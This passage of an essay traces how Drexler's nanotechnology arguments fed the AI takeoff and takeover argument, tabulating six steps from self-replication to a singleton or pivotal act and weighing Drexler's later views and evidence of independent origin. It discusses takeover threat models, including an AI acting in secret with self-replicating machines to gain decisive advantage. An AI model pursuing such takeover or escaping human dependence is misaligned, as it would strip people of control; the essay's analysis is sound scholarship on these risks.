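The idea of self-sufficiency is harder to trace to Good or the atomic bomb. Good's machine designs better machines, but he does not explain who would build them, and the United States needed an enormous industry to make its bombs. Drexler's leading force can build everything from common materials. This idea may owe something to O'Neill, whose space colonies were also meant to be closed worlds, and to the self-copying lunar factory that a NASA group designed in 1980. If so, Hanson was right to treat the space colony, the assembler and the all-powerful AI as versions of one dream. The clearest early source for the idea in AI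 is Yudkowsky, who cited Drexler on fast infrastructures in 1998 and used the nanofactory in 2008 to show what a group without suppliers could do.

The table applies this to each of the six steps. "Both" means that the AI version has a documented link to nanotechnology and a plausible source outside it.

| Step in Drexler's argument | AI version | Source outside nanotechnology | Nanotechnology source | Result |
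|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication is fast | AI multiplies itself or its machines | Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, 1940s | Drexler's replicators, as the AI's way to act quickly | Both |
| The designs are ready | Hardware waits for the right program | Vinge, who expected software to lag behind hardware | Design-ahead of an AI, in Yudkowsky's plan | Both |
| Machines do the engineering | An AI improves itself | Good, 1965 | Drexler's automated engineers | Earlier source |
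| The leader needs no suppliers | One project outgrows the world | No clear one | Fast infrastructures and the nanofactory | Nanotechnology |
| A short lead becomes supremacy | Decisive strategic advantage | The atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Gubrud's arms race | Both |
| The leader stops its rivals | Singleton or pivotal act | The Baruch Plan and calls for preventive war, 1940s | *Engines of Creation*, which Bostrom cites | Both |

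The judgement on the third step is the firmest, because Good's paper came much earlier and the later writers name him. The judgement on the second is more debatable. Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, so thinking machines would not arrive until computers were well beyond the power of a brain. He was describing a hardware overhang, though he didn't use the term, and the idea follows from ordinary experience with programming. But Yudkowsky, who had read both Vinge and Drexler, used Drexler's word for it.

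If Drexler had never written his book, people would probably still have argued about an intelligence explosion and about what the first country to have one would do. McCray similarly thinks that thousands of researchers would be working on nanotechnology today without Drexler, though perhaps under another name or in more scattered groups. The AI argument, however, would have lacked a quick way to get from a clever program to control of the physical world. Somebody might have thought of another one, such as engineered microbes, but without a worked-out proposal to cite, people would have found it much harder to claim that a takeover could happen in days.

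### Drexler's later views

Drexler has moved away from parts of both arguments. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safe "exponential manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*. They argued that a molecular factory doesn't need free-living replicators. The factory can make the parts for another factory even if its machines are fixed in place and can't live off natural resources or mutate. They wanted governments to prohibit anything that resembled a dangerous replicator. They thought such a device would be possible, but very hard to build and of little use to anyone.

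In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler were much more worried about ordinary weapons than about runaway self-replicating machines, because weapons would be easier to make and would attract more money. They recommended treating the dangers as a matter of military competition and arms control. Drexler had thus dropped the swarm of replicators but kept the rapid growth in production and the arms race, which his argument about power depends on.

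Some writers on AI kept the idea of a swarm of self-replicating machines. The machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario run on sunlight and air, and Phoenix and Drexler thought nobody would have much reason to build such machines. That objection is weaker for an AI that wants to act in secret and without relying on people, since it might have a reason that a manufacturer lacks. Their other objection, that such machines are far harder to make than a factory, applies to an AI too. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, Drexler asked people to distinguish between the manufacturing in *Engines of Creation*, where he described replicators that could consume the biosphere, and the kind he wrote about in *Nanosystems* and afterwards.

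Unexpectedly, Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, argues against expecting one dominant AI with goals of its own. He points out that companies develop AI systems to perform particular tasks, and that developing AI is itself a set of such tasks. As AI systems take over more of this development work, progress can speed up a great deal, but the improvements go into many separate products, and no single system has to rewrite itself, so people could have superhuman help with anything they wanted without creating a superhuman agent.

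He also answered Bostrom's list of superpowers by arguing that an AI far better than people at strategy or hacking has power over the world only if nobody else has systems of similar ability. If many others do, they can use those systems to prepare defences before a hostile AI appears.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. In 1986 Drexler already thought that technical AI was enough for the great leap, and his active shields were meant to be defences prepared in advance. The focus on a single mind with its own ambitions came mostly from other people, who could find that idea in Good and Vinge.

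Developments in AI so far partly support both his view and the opposing one. Companies now sell agents that pursue long tasks with little supervision, and a customer may prefer one capable agent to a collection of tools that somebody has to coordinate. But these agents run in very large numbers, on jobs that people give them, and several companies make them.

Since 2024 Drexler has developed this view in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He treats intelligence as a resource that people can organize in many ways, and hopes that the prospect of abundance will make rivals readier to cooperate. This hope rests on how much each side could gain by sharing. If two powers each control half the world's resources and AI will multiply the total a thousandfold, sharing would double each power's resources about ten times. Seizing everything would add only one more doubling, and the power that tried it would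 risk losing the rest. But a government that mainly fears its rival may care more about its share than about the total, and this argument does little to address that concern.

Not everyone thinks Drexler's new views deserve attention. In the discussion of *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalled thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists had made in 1995. By this reader's account, Drexler's came out worst. He had expected working assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen patients by 2026. The same reader credited him with predicting, in 1986, a worldwide hypertext system. The record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to reject an argument about what would follow if someone built an assembler, because nobody has built one.

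### What a shared origin proves

The history of Yudkowsky's argument affects how much weight to give its agreement with Drexler's, but it does not settle whether the argument is correct. Even if Yudkowsky had taken every step from Drexler, each step could still be right about AI, and a critic would have to show what was wrong with it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first group to get a transformative technology could dominate the world. They then read a careful argument for this claim, of a kind made twice as often for true claims as for false ones. Their estimate should rise to 33 percent. A second argument of the same quality should raise it to 50 percent if it was reached independently, but should leave it at 33 percent if it is a copy of the first.

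The assembler argument partly shaped the argument for AI takeoff, and its influence varied from step to step. Good and Drexler both concluded that machines would come to design better machines, and they seem to have started from different places, so their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion. On self-sufficiency, the AI argument took its main example from nanotechnology, so finding the claim in both literatures is not independent confirmation.

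If Hanson is right that futurists in general are too fond of self-sufficiency, Drexler and Yudkowsky could have made the same mistake even if neither had read the other. Members of a textual community also tend to hear the same objections and accept the same replies, so agreement among ten people who learned about takeoff from the same mailing list is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views independently.

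By the same reasoning, critics would be wrong to dismiss the AI argument just because assemblers never came. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and there was none. This counts against his forecasting and against any scenario in which an AI gets assemblers within days, but not against Good's loop, which never depended on them. An objection to one argument applies to the other only where both rely on the same claim. For instance, the failure of simulated tools to place carbon atoms on diamond affects how an AI might act on the world, but not whether it could improve its own software.

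Evidence from outside the tradition can test the argument in a way that agreement within it cannot. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic bears on the third step, and its reliability doesn't depend on the idea of an assembler. There is no comparable evidence yet for the fourth step, where the AI argument draws most on Drexler, because the leading AI companies still buy their chips.
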